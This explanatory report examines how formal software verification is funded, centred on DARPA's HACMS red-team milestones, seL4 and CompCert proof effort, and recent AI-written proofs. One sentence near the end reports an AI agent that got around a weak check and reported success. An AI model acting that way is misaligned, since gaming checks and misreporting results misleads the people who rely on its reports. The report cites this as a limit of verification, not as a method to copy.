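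Most of the people who praised HACMS had a part in it. The seL4 kernel was one of DARPA's reasons for funding the program, and the Australian group behind it became a performer. Galois was another performer, and Launchbury, one of its founders, later managed the program. The program's managers then wrote the account of its results, some of which they describe as "hard to overstate". None of this is improper, and Galois was working on HACMS before Launchbury joined DARPA.

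Peer review would not solve this, because in such a small field the reviewers would be the applicants' rivals, co-authors and former students. When an ARPA-E director is recused from a proposal because of a conflict of interest, another director handles it, but an agency with a single verification specialist has nobody suitable to take over.

Ties between managers and the organizations they fund may be useful. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, a preliminary paper by Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025), studied DARPA's payments between 2012 and 2019. A recipient counted as "connected" if the program manager had previously worked or studied there. Connected recipients received about $16–20 million each on average, against $3–5 million for the rest. They also produced more patents, with more citations. These differences in patents and citations remained after controlling for the recipients'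 earlier patents and DARPA funding, and appeared only in programs that the connected manager ran, not in other programs that paid the same organizations. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers know things about their former colleagues that an outsider could not learn from the record.

This is decent evidence against crude favoritism, in which managers hand money to friends who can't do the work. But a manager could still favor a good former employer over a slightly better stranger, and connected recipients would still look impressive on average. Patents are also a poor measure for verification, which mainly produces proofs and, often, software that anyone may use for free.

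A well-connected manager seems to add most in a small field when choosing teams, because one person can know nearly every serious group and what each is good at. Introductions within the field seem less valuable. The managers in Fuchs's study were valuable because they connected scientists who were keeping their work from each other, whereas verification researchers mostly know each other already. HACMS gave them contact they had lacked, with helicopter builders at Boeing and with professional attackers who break into computers, and that probably mattered more than any introduction within the field. The attackers also gave the program a judge from outside the verification community.

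Formal verification's track record depends less on Fisher than her career might suggest. The groups behind seL4 and CompCert did their main work before she started HACMS, two other people saw that program through to its end, and ARIA launched Safeguarded AI before she arrived. Starting new programs depends more on people like her. A DARPA program normally exists because a manager wanted to run it, and there are so few verification experts to recruit that the agency may go years without anyone who has the background to propose a program in the field. As head of ARIA, Fisher can address this problem in Britain, but DARPA needs someone else to do so in the US.

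## Phases, milestones and red teams in DARPA's HACMS program

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) is the best case for running verification research on the ARPA model. DARPA funded it from 2012 to 2017, and after about three years, software built with formal methods was flying a full-sized helicopter. The program was organized around repeated tests by a red team, a group of security experts paid to attack a system. At the end of each 18-month phase, the researchers had to give the red team working vehicles to attack.

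### Teams and vehicles

DARPA's slides for applicants divided the work among five kinds of performer. Vehicle makers would supply military vehicles and teach the other performers how the vehicles worked. Two groups of formal-methods researchers would develop tools, one for operating systems and the other for control systems, the software that keeps a vehicle stable and on course. A fourth group would integrate the parts. The fifth, the red team, had to assess the unmodified vehicles within the first six months and the rebuilt ones by the end of every phase.

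DARPA also told applicants that it would not evaluate the teams competitively and did not expect to drop any of them between phases. That is unusual for an agency whose managers are supposed to move money toward whatever is working, but it suited HACMS because the teams' work had to fit together. A drone needs both a verified kernel and control software to fly, so cutting the weakest team would have left the vehicle without a necessary part.

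The vehicles came in pairs, each with an open "experimental" vehicle that every researcher could inspect and modify and a "transition" vehicle that belonged to a company or was otherwise restricted. The program's Air Team had a hobbyist quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly empty or with up to two pilots. According to Fisher and colleagues, researchers tried their tools on the quadcopter first. Boeing's engineers, the only people with access to the helicopter, then applied the tools to it.

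DARPA did not require the formal-methods researchers to have security clearances, and one of the most important groups was Australian. This arrangement let them do most of their work on the quadcopter, which involved no secrets. The risk was that their solutions might not carry over to a more complex vehicle. DARPA had warned applicants that securing a key part of a complex vehicle would be more persuasive than securing the whole of a simple one. In Phase 2, the Air Team rebuilt the quadcopter to resemble the helicopter more closely.

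By 2015 the plans also listed an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car, and the red team assessed another ground vehicle at the start of Phase 3. The published accounts cover these vehicles in much less detail than the two aircraft.

### About $106 million

The program costs in the table below come from Defense Department budget documents. These are DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) and two DARPA documents titled *Information & Communications Technology*, from February 2015 and May 2017. Where two documents cover the same year, the table uses the later one.

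| Fiscal year | HACMS funding ($ million) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8.3 | Reported after the year ended |
| 2013 | 16.1 | Budgeted |
| 2014 | 23.9 | Reported after the year ended |
| 2015 | 24.0 | Budgeted |
| 2016 | 20.5 | Reported after the year ended |
| 2017 | 13.0 | Budgeted |

The total is about $106 million, an approximate figure because three of the six amounts are budgets, which can change. For 2016, DARPA asked for $34.5 million and ended up with about 40% less. The documents give no reason for the drop. They show no money for HACMS in 2018, when Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, a new program that built on HACMS technology, was due to start with $17 million.

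### The first attack

DARPA barred the attackers from touching the vehicles but gave them full knowledge of them, including the design documents and all the source code. According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, they even took part in the design meetings. Nobody could therefore pass the test by keeping a weakness secret. Fisher and colleagues justify the ban on physical attacks by pointing out that remote attacks scale. An attacker who can break into one vehicle by radio may be able to break into hundreds at once, while a physical attacker has to reach each one.

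The red team first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It took over the quadcopter in flight and shut out the legitimate operator. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, since the manufacturer had probably cared more that someone could always control the drone than who that person was. According to DARPA's online case study *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber-attack. The red team quickly got into the helicopter's computers and then reached the one that controlled its flight.

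The researchers used the weaknesses listed in these first results to decide what to verify. The results also made the later tests easier to interpret. They showed that this red team could break into ordinary vehicles in the time allowed, so incompetence would be an unlikely explanation if it failed later.

### Phase 1: a safer quadcopter

The Air Team's drone began as an ArduCopter, whose software was an undivided block with no security. The team spent the first six months on fairly ordinary engineering. It moved the software to a slightly more powerful chip and separated the autopilot from hardware details. Then it began to replace the old code.

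Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language that Galois created for the program. Software for small devices is usually written in C, which lets a programmer write past the end of a block of memory by mistake. Attackers can sometimes use such mistakes to run their own code. Ivory is deliberately more limited than C, and its compiler produces C code that is memory-safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. The team could therefore get this property largely from the language, without writing a long proof by hand for each component.

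Galois also created Tower, which describes the tasks that run at the same time on the drone and the connections between them. Tower's compiler produces both code and a model of the whole system. The avionics company Rockwell Collins worked with the University of Minnesota on AGREE, a tool for reasoning about such models. Rockwell Collins led the aircraft research, according to Bellamy (2016) in *DARPA Program Makes Progress With Aircraft Cyber Security Research*.

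AGREE relies on a contract for each component, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. For example, the radio component might guarantee that it passes on only authenticated messages, and the flight controller might assume that the messages it receives are authenticated. AGREE can check that the guarantee covers the assumption. If every such link holds and each component satisfies its contract, the team can prove properties of the whole drone without reasoning about all its code at once.

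The team proved that the drone was memory-safe and that it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. A drone that ignored all messages would satisfy the second property, so the team also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the drone. This proof doesn't cover messages that never arrive, so an enemy who jams the radio can still cut the drone off.

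Fisher and colleagues report that the finished drone, the SMACCMCopter, had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance code". DARPA's case study adds that the original had 100,000 lines, of which the team rewrote about 80,000. "High-assurance" does not mean that the team proved every line correct. Heiser and Steel (2014), in *Building Effective Operating Systems in Cyber Defence*, put the cost of seL4, which did have such a proof, at $400 a line. At that price, 80,000 lines would have cost $32 million, but the whole HACMS program had about $24 million for its first two fiscal years. Heiser and Steel, who worked at the organization that built seL4, estimated that a repeat would cost half as much, which would still have taken two-thirds of that two-year budget for one drone.

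For most of the code, then, the assurance came from a safer language and a few proofs about the system as a whole. The drone had also lost some features. It could hold its altitude and direction but had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a GPS route.

The Air Team delivered the drone after 16 months, leaving the red team six weeks to attack it, but the red team could not break in. A security expert at DARPA called the unmanned aircraft "probably the most secure UAV on the planet". The headline of AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot* was stronger, but Fisher, quoted in the same article, claimed only that such systems were "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks", which is much closer to what the team had proved.

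### Phase 2: attackers on board

Few vehicle makers will ever rewrite all their software, so in Phase 2 the Air Team added unverified software to its drone. The team gave the drone one computer to control the flight and another to handle the mission, including communicating with the ground station and choosing the route. The mission computer ran Linux, a general-purpose operating system far too large to verify, and an application that processed camera images.

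The seL4 kernel divided the mission computer into two partitions that could affect each other only through channels the designers allowed. Linux and the camera application ran in one partition, and the verified, security-critical code ran in the other. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way.

The separation rested on a proof that seL4's developers had already completed. Heiser and Steel noted in 2014 that, besides the start-up code and timing channels, the proof left out multicore chips, the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and some of its privileged state. An attack could therefore show whether any of these gaps let a capable attacker break the separation on a real vehicle, which the proof could not.

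The red team, again given the source code and six weeks, first tried to break in from outside and failed. In the more demanding test, the team started with full administrator rights over the Linux partition and could run any program there. It could wreck the camera application but could not get out of the partition or disturb the rest of the vehicle. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and wrecked the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

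The helicopter flew with the new software at the end of Phase 2, a full phase, or 18 months, ahead of plan. A safety pilot on board noticed no difference in how it handled, which answered a common worry that verified software is too slow for real use.

Fisher and colleagues call this approach a "cyber-retrofit", by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The owner rebuilds the foundations and puts the existing rooms back on top. This idea probably did more than the number of verified lines of code to make the results attractive to armed forces with many old vehicles.

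### Who was in the helicopter

According to DARPA's case study, the red team attacked the Little Bird in flight with two test pilots aboard, and DARPA was so sure of the software that it was willing to risk their lives. But Fisher and colleagues, writing in 2017, say the in-flight attack was on the quadcopter. They mention one safety pilot in the helicopter, and only when describing how it handled.

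The two accounts may describe different occasions. The case study places the crewed attack at the end of the program. Fisher and colleagues also describe a final demonstration, in which malicious software on board failed to make the helicopter leave its permitted area, but they don't say whether anyone was aboard. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), doesn't resolve this, because its summary of the attacks mentions no crewed flight and leaves the details to separate assessment reports.

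The attack on the flying quadcopter is therefore safer to cite. It would be odd for three program managers to leave out a successful attack test with two lives at stake, though they may have had reasons. This hardly affects the technical result, because all the accounts agree that the attackers failed to escape from the Linux partition on either aircraft.

### Phase 3 and the red team's report

In Phase 3 the Air Team extended the verified parts of both aircraft. Boeing's helicopter received flight-control code generated from Ivory and a module that reliably determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. Both aircraft also received a geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the helicopter's new safety modules functionally correct and used seL4 to protect them from tampering. The final demonstration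 included a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malicious software and a camera with malicious software preinstalled. Neither could force the helicopter out of its set area. The researchers also began studying other military systems that might use the tools.

Fisher's short account says that after the first attack the red team never again managed to disrupt the rebuilt vehicles, and DARPA's case study says that nobody has hacked the system "to this day". Draper Laboratory led the red team with the security company Assured Information Security and the University of Oxford. The team's own report credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but it also says that the tests at the end of each phase uncovered many more vulnerabilities, which the researchers then removed, and that some remained when the program ended.

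Draper sorts the remaining problems into three categories, one of which is faults in specifications. The red team violated the geofence on one of the air vehicles, and it found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the designers had modeled its braking badly.

Other problems were in communications security, many aspects of which had been ruled out of scope early in the program. Draper calls the resulting vulnerabilities unsurprising. The last category was misuse of the tools. Non-experts sometimes misunderstood what a tool had verified and built insecure systems because they believed they had more protection than they did.

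These findings appear to conflict with the claim that nobody ever disrupted a rebuilt vehicle, if that claim includes the ground vehicles. In 2012, DARPA counted an attack as successful if it kept users from completing their mission, which a crash would normally do. The claim may still be true of the two aircraft if "disrupt" means breaking in or taking control. Draper doesn't say which aircraft left its geofence, or under what conditions. Where the accounts differ, the red team's deserves more weight, because its members carried out the attacks and had less reason than the program's managers to make the vehicles look good.

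### Why the attack worked as a milestone

The red team's attack gave the vague goal of security a pass-or-fail test on a known date. To be ready for it, the teams had to combine their parts into an aircraft that flew. A team with an elegant proof about a component that didn't work with the others would have had little to deliver.

The test was also harder to game than a count of verified lines of code, because teams couldn't choose where the attackers would look. The red team checked that each vehicle could still do its job, so a team couldn't pass by disabling a drone's functions to make it secure.

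Another advantage was that the test left the choice of methods open. The Air Team could use a full proof where one already existed, as with seL4, use a safer language for most of the remaining code, and isolate the software it could not fix. A milestone requiring functional correctness everywhere would probably have been impossible to meet in 18 months. If the milestone had counted proofs, the team would have received no credit for the isolation, which turned out to be among the most useful parts of the design.

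DARPA had planned something closer to the stricter milestone. In its 2013 budget document, it expected the researchers to prove "full functional correctness" for the core operating system and selected control systems that year. The 2015 document doesn't list this among the achievements of 2014, and it includes nearly the same goal, for an extended operating system, in the plans for 2015. In the same document, DARPA planned to produce assurance cases in 2016 for at least six security properties of whole vehicles. An assurance case is an organized argument, backed by proofs and other evidence, that a system has some property. The goal had shifted from proving that the software did everything right to showing that it would not do certain dangerous things. This was a sensible change, and because the test was based on attacks, DARPA could make it without having to declare the program a failure.

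It is less clear that the attack would work as a go/no-go review. DARPA had said it didn't plan to eliminate teams, and none of the accounts describes a team losing its money after a bad result. The researchers received the red team's findings as a list of things to repair in the next phase. This probably made cooperation easier, since people are more willing to invite attackers to their design meetings if they won't lose their jobs over a weakness the attackers find. But it also means HACMS offers no evidence about what to do with a team whose proof is sound but late, which is the hardest decision a manager faces in this field.

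### What the test could not show

Some of the limits come from the rules. The program assumed that the hardware was correct, so a flaw in a processor could undermine everything built on it. Excluding physical attacks was reasonable for a first program, but an enemy can shoot down a military drone, take it apart and study it. Phase 3 relaxed this rule a little by including a disloyal maintenance worker and a compromised camera. The rules also excluded much of communications security, which is more troubling because an unmanned vehicle depends on its radio link.

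The red team's six weeks of failure are also weaker evidence than a proof. If a vehicle has one serious flaw and the team has an even chance of finding it in the time allowed, the vehicle will pass half the time. A second test by the same people doesn't necessarily cut that to a quarter, since they may overlook the same flaw again. The team's first attacks suggest that it was very likely to find ordinary flaws, but they are little evidence of how well it could find subtle ones. DARPA reports that outsiders also failed in a "hack the drone" challenge at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference. This strengthens the evidence because different attackers make different mistakes, though a hostile government could spend years on the problem.

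The tests also can't separate the effect of formal methods from the effect of good engineering. The original quadcopter had no security at all, and checking who was sending commands would have stopped many attacks. The Air Team added this check, but at the same time it changed the chip, the operating system, the programming language and the architecture. To measure how much the proofs contributed, DARPA would have needed the same red team to attack a second drone, hardened by conventional means at similar cost, but no such drone existed. The partition test comes closest to measuring the proofs' contribution, because isolation is exactly what seL4's proof guarantees. Even so, a well-made kernel without a proof might also have held out for six weeks.

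The red team also tried to check some of the code mathematically, which was hard to do as outsiders. Draper and Oxford built tools that turn a finished program into a model and check whether everything the model can do is allowed by a specification. Oxford's checker can handle trillions of possible states, but two 32-bit variables alone have about 18 billion billion combinations, so the tools had to simplify. Over almost five years, the team proved that a small program for blinking lights behaved correctly and showed that its tools could find a weakness its members had already discovered by hand. Fisher and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop code and proof together and avoid verifying existing software. A funder can therefore expect an independent team to be able to attack a verified vehicle within six weeks, but not to repeat the verification in anything like that time.

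The red team, like most of the people who have praised HACMS, was part of the program. It worked under a DARPA contract and followed the program manager's advice on which code to analyze with its mathematical tools. Even so, its report is the most critical of the accounts, which is a point in its favor. But the summary omits how many vulnerabilities remained at the end and how serious they were, so an outsider can tell that the vehicles became much harder to attack but not how much danger remained.

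## How long landmark proofs take compared with a program

Whether a serious proof takes a decade depends on what one counts. The answer matters because a program lasts five years at most, and a common objection to funding proofs through programs is that proofs take too long. Person-years measure the work, calendar time runs from the start of the project to the finished theorem, and time to deployment runs until somebody relies on the proved system. The tools behind the proof may also be older than the project. For seL4 and CompCert, the two proofs that gave DARPA the confidence to fund HACMS, only the time to deployment and the age of the tools come to ten years or more.

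### seL4 took about five years

*seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) dates the kernel's development to 2004–2009. Fisher and colleagues report the team's own estimate that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and work on the tools and methods needed for the proof took nine. That makes 22 person-years in about five years, or the work of four or five people.

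Published totals differ because they leave out different parts of the work. The table in Fisher and colleagues' paper gives 13 person-years for the kernel and the proof, excluding the tools. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 person-years for the verification, which includes the proof and the tools but not the kernel.

Published line counts for seL4 also differ. Fisher and colleagues describe about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof, while Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 of proof. The smaller figures fit the original 2009 theorem, and the larger ones probably include the security proofs and other extensions that the team added later. If so, dividing 480,000 lines by 11 person-years would overstate productivity, giving about 44,000 lines per person per year, more than twice the rate from the smaller count.

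Boeing's helicopter flew with seL4 on board in 2015, six years after the proof and about 11 years after the project began. Other users came slowly too. The team didn't open-source the kernel until 2014. By 2020 a communication device built on it had approval for defense use up to the "secret" level, while a second military device was still undergoing security evaluation.

The 22 person-years exclude the earlier work that the seL4 proof built on. Isabelle, the proof assistant used for the proof, first appeared in 1986. The kernel belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, which dates from the mid-1990s, and its designers had more than a decade of experience with earlier L4 kernels. When they later extended the proof to the binary code, they used a mathematical model of Arm processors that researchers at Cambridge had built.

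### CompCert took less work and waited longer

Fisher and colleagues put CompCert at three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof combined. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates the result to 2005, when Coq had been available for 16 years. In 2017 people were still working to get the compiler accepted in aviation, and it was qualified for ATR aircraft in 2026, about 21 years after the proof. Most of that wait was probably due to aviation's demanding software rules, which apply even to a compiler that has been proved correct. Customers outside aviation could buy a commercial version years before that qualification.

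seL4 needed several times as much work as CompCert, although both are of production quality. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a compiler has a short specification, because the translated program only has to do what the original prescribes, whereas a microkernel's specification has to describe every service the kernel offers. Second, CompCert translates a program in more than ten separate passes, and Leroy could prove each pass correct independently, but in a microkernel nearly everything depends on everything else.

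Daniel Matichuk and colleagues examined about 15,000 theorems in 2015, many of them from seL4, and found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of its formal statement, so a statement twice as long would need about four times as much proof. They measured single theorems rather than whole systems. If the same rule held for systems, splitting a specification into ten independent parts of equal length would cut the total proof to a tenth, since each part would need a hundredth of the original. Real systems never divide so neatly, but the pattern helps explain why a modular compiler took relatively little work to verify.

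The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is a better example of a proof that took a decade. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but referees could not fully check it. In 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to produce a version that a computer could check, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. He and his collaborators finished in 2014. Flyspeck's planned effort was about the same as seL4's, but it took more than twice as many calendar years.

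### Smaller proofs

Fisher and colleagues collected figures for eight verified systems from the original papers. Where a paper did not report code and proof sizes separately, the table gives the combined size.

| System | Kind of software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| CompCert | C compiler | 42,000 combined | | 3 |
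| FSCQ | File system | 24,000 combined | | Under 5 |
| CertiKOS | Hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC | Cryptographic functions | 407 | 14,400 | Not available |
| RockSalt | Sandbox that confines untrusted code in a browser | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 |
| Nucleus | Garbage collector, which frees unused memory | 6,000 combined | | 0.75 |
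| Quark | Web browser | 5,500 combined | | 0.5 |

The seven systems with figures took at most about 25 person-years in total, and seL4 accounts for half of that. Most of the others are research prototypes with limited features, which partly explains why they took so little effort. Quark doesn't resolve Dodds's complaint that nobody can specify a browser, because its 5,500 lines of code and proof can only cover a few of a browser's properties.

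The table also leaves out failed attempts, because people rarely publish the person-years that went into them. An agency that has to fund those attempts too would spend more per finished proof than the table suggests.

### What fits in 54 months

HACMS ran for four and a half years. seL4 took 22 person-years, including work on the kernel and the tools, so about five people could have finished it in that time. CompCert would have needed less than one full-time person. At Heiser and Steel's estimate of $400 a line, 10,000 lines would cost $4 million, about 4% of what DARPA spent on HACMS.

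This calculation slightly understates the objection, because it uses a total that nobody knew until the proof was finished. In 2004 no one had proved a complete, general-purpose kernel correct. A program manager would have had to allow for the project taking 22 person-years, or 60, or producing no theorem at all. A go/no-go review of seL4 at month 18 would have come about three years before the main result. The manager could have looked at definitions and partial proofs but would have had little way to tell whether the rest could be proved.

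CompCert's progress would have been easier for a program manager to judge because each compiler pass has its own theorem. If a team had finished three of ten passes, its manager could make a reasonable guess about the other seven. A kernel proof has fewer such intermediate results, so the ARPA model suits modular systems better, even when the total work is the same.

Tools are harder to justify within a program. They took nine of seL4's 22 person-years to build, and a manager who has promised a verified kernel may well see that time as a delay. But later teams can reuse the tools. Heiser and Steel thought a second kernel would cost half as much as the first. That saving goes to whoever funds the second kernel, so an agency that closes each program before the next begins may never benefit from it.

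A manager also can't necessarily speed up a proof by hiring more people. Ten people would not have proved seL4 in half the time, because the parts of the kernel depend on each other so much that each person has to wait for other people's results. Work on the proof also has to start before the software is finished because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, programmers who know that a proof is coming can choose designs that make it easier. A program that scheduled the proof for its last 18 months would lose that advantage.

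### Keeping a proof true

A proof applies only to the code and the machine it describes. The first seL4 proof covered the kernel on Arm v6, a 32-bit processor design. Heiser and colleagues report that moving it to Arm v7 was a minor job. But the team did not finish the proof for 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most laptops and servers at the time, until 2018. By 2017 the team had verified an extension that lets the kernel host other operating systems. It was also re-verifying the kernel after redesigning what the developers considered its most serious shortcoming, the way it divided up processor time.

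By 2020 the version for multicore processors still had no proof. Its designers let several cores access the same data at once to keep it fast, which makes the code very hard to reason about.

Much of this happened after HACMS ended in 2017. If the 200,000 lines in the smaller count proved the theorem that made seL4 famous, more than half of the 480,000 lines in the later count were added afterward. Some of the new lines prove new properties, so not all of them are maintenance. But a kernel that nobody re-verifies is stuck on old chips with old features, and a program that ends with the first theorem leaves somebody else to fund the re-verification.

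### What HACMS inherited

When the managers of HACMS launched the program in 2012, seL4 had been verified for about three years and CompCert for about seven, so they did not take on the risk of a first kernel proof. Gernot Heiser, who led the work on seL4, calls the kernel a main motivation for the program. He has an interest in the claim, but the managers also regarded seL4 and CompCert as crucial to the decision to fund it.

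The earlier funding came from outside the United States. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research organization that later became part of Data61, built seL4, and Leroy worked at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. The Australian team's funders paid for five years of work without knowing whether the proof would be finished.

If DARPA had instead started the kernel from scratch in 2012 and the team had worked at the same pace, the proof would have arrived in 2017, the program's last year. The red team could not have tested verified partitions in Phase 2, and the helicopter could not have flown with a proved kernel in 2015. The program would still have had Ivory and its safer drone code, but would have lost the part of the design that let old, unverified software fly safely.

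One reading of this history, which the dates support, is that DARPA waits until patient funders have shown that something is possible, then spends more money and produces an impressive demonstration.

The other reading is that DARPA made the proofs useful. A verified kernel protects nobody until a real system runs it, and HACMS put seL4 into vehicles that professional attackers then failed to take over. Heiser and colleagues used what they learned from deployments to revise the kernel and its proofs. In Phase 3, the quadcopter received a version of seL4 with real-time extensions, which address the kernel's old weakness in handling time. The program's researchers also did some new proofs, including those for the helicopter's safety modules.

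seL4 benefited from HACMS, but HACMS depended more on seL4 and CompCert. seL4 would probably have found users without HACMS, though more slowly, since its developers were already looking for them and soon released it to everyone. DARPA might not have funded HACMS at all if seL4 and CompCert had not existed. The program is therefore good evidence that the ARPA model can turn proofs into working systems, but weak evidence that it can produce a first proof as large as seL4's or CompCert's.

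### Millions of lines of machine-written proof

All of these durations come from people writing proofs by hand. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work was a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company.

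The method starts from fuzzing, which tests a library by feeding it random data and watching for crashes. Many open-source projects already have a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the data to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how the pipeline turns each harness into a theorem. It compiles the harness and library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design, and adds checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes. It then combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process. The theorem states that the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes the proof and Rocq checks it.

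The team applied this to 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library, and the pipeline generated a new theorem for the repaired version. OpenNET's Russian-language account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. That is 375 times the larger figure for seL4. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

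The comparison with seL4 overstates the AI's achievement, because "never crashes" is a much weaker property than functional correctness. A library that always returned the wrong answer could pass if its harness didn't check the answer. Some harnesses do check more, such as whether decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows its published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team did.

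Another limit is that a typical harness calls the library in a fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in chunks. Its harness opens the input, makes a single read of up to 64 bytes and closes it, and the proof succeeds. But the code compares each request with the total size of the input instead of with what remains. A program that requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte input will therefore read 16 bytes past the end, an error the proof doesn't cover because the harness reads only once.

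Lim and colleagues have a stake in the criticism, because their group has worked on fuzzing for more than a decade and they are promoting their own alternative, but the example is easy to check. Their alternative is a harness that allows every legal order of calls. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge, and they expect these to be harder to prove because an agent must reason about call sequences of any length.

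On 10 November Google DeepMind announced a proof of a stronger property for a narrower target. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents from a system called AlphaProof Code wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives about 6.5 million lines. The two figures may count different things, such as code the agents wrote and code that other tools generated. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

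Cost still limits this approach. Lim and colleagues list cheaper proof generation and better reuse of proofs across libraries that share a component among the improvements needed before verification becomes as routine as fuzzing. They also want to go beyond single-threaded RISC-V programs, and work on x86 has already begun. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. The x86 architecture is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used, and the team relied on human experts to guide the AI.

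### Which delays AI removes

AI has cut the person-years these proofs take. Three people spent five months, or 1.25 person-years, on the original proof of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that built a new, independent proof of the same library without changing its executable code, though people still had to supply the top-level specification and a library of trusted facts. The system also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, but only the portable version, not the faster ones written for particular processors.

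These results also weaken the HACMS managers' advice against verifying existing software. The managers gave that advice partly because experts had to extract the required properties from old code, and agents can now do much of that work.

Calendar time has also fallen, most of all in mathematics. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Flyspeck, by comparison, took 11 years. Gains on more modest projects are smaller. According to Lean (2026), the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, roughly four times as long. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to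 find the new proof strategies.

Some of the speed comes from parallel work, which seL4's small team could not use to the same extent. The Fermat proof ran on Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped to build. The platform keeps all the statements in one tree and splits the proof into "missions" that people and agents can tackle at the same time (DAPLab, 2026). One agent can prove that B follows from A while another is still working on A. This works once someone has chosen good intermediate statements. For Fermat, the opening part of the argument followed a detailed plan from a project at Imperial College London.

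Landmark proofs still depend on tools that took years to develop. The Fermat proof builds on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that volunteers had been writing in Lean for years, and Anthropic credits the Imperial project and an earlier one for 106 adapted files. AI can at least translate existing proofs from one proof assistant to another. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks. That is fast for a system that originally took three person-years, but the agents had a finished proof to translate.

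The biggest change for a program manager may be in judging feasibility. In 2004, nobody could have cheaply tested whether the seL4 proof was feasible. A manager in 2026 can set agents to work on a proposed theorem during the year of planning before a program starts, and learn within weeks whether a proof looks possible. A successful attempt would settle the question, but the theorem might still be provable if the agents fail. A go/no-go review is also less likely to cancel a sound proof halfway through when the proof takes less time than the interval between reviews.

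Upkeep is a more mixed case. When the code changes, an agent can often prove the theorem again from scratch, as the pipeline already does whenever Claude repairs a library. Proofs about compiled programs often need to be redone, because even a new compiler version produces different machine code. Upkeep then requires recurring spending on computing rather than the time of scarce specialists.

Old proofs may be hard to work with if people ever have to read or adapt them. Anthropic says that most of the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Proof style is partly a choice. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for about 5,100 theorems. Instructions to the agents helped keep the proofs manageable, and only 14 proofs were longer than 500 lines.

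Re-running a proof also does not help with a bad specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports two defects that survived verification in AI-written security software. One piece of code worked for only one setting of a cryptographic scheme, and another derived a key with elements in the wrong order. In a different failure, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. People found these faults by checking more than the proof, and that work has not become 20 times cheaper.

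AI has shortened deployment less than any other delay. About 21 years passed between the CompCert proof and the ATR qualification. If Leroy had produced the whole proof in a week, he would have saved at most about three years of work, and the compiler would still not have been qualified for the aircraft until about 2023. For seL4, six of the 11 years before the helicopter flight came after the proof was finished.

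## Funding proof work between and after programs

A three-to-five-year program can't cover all the upkeep a proof needs, or the decades that can pass before people rely on it. The rest of the money has to come from later programs, funders that work differently, or organizations that exist to maintain the tools.

### From CRASH to PROVERS

DARPA has funded work on provably secure software for most of the time since 2010, under a succession of names.

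| Program | Announced or begun | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| CRASH (Clean-Slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts) | 2010 | Redesign computers from scratch to resist attack |
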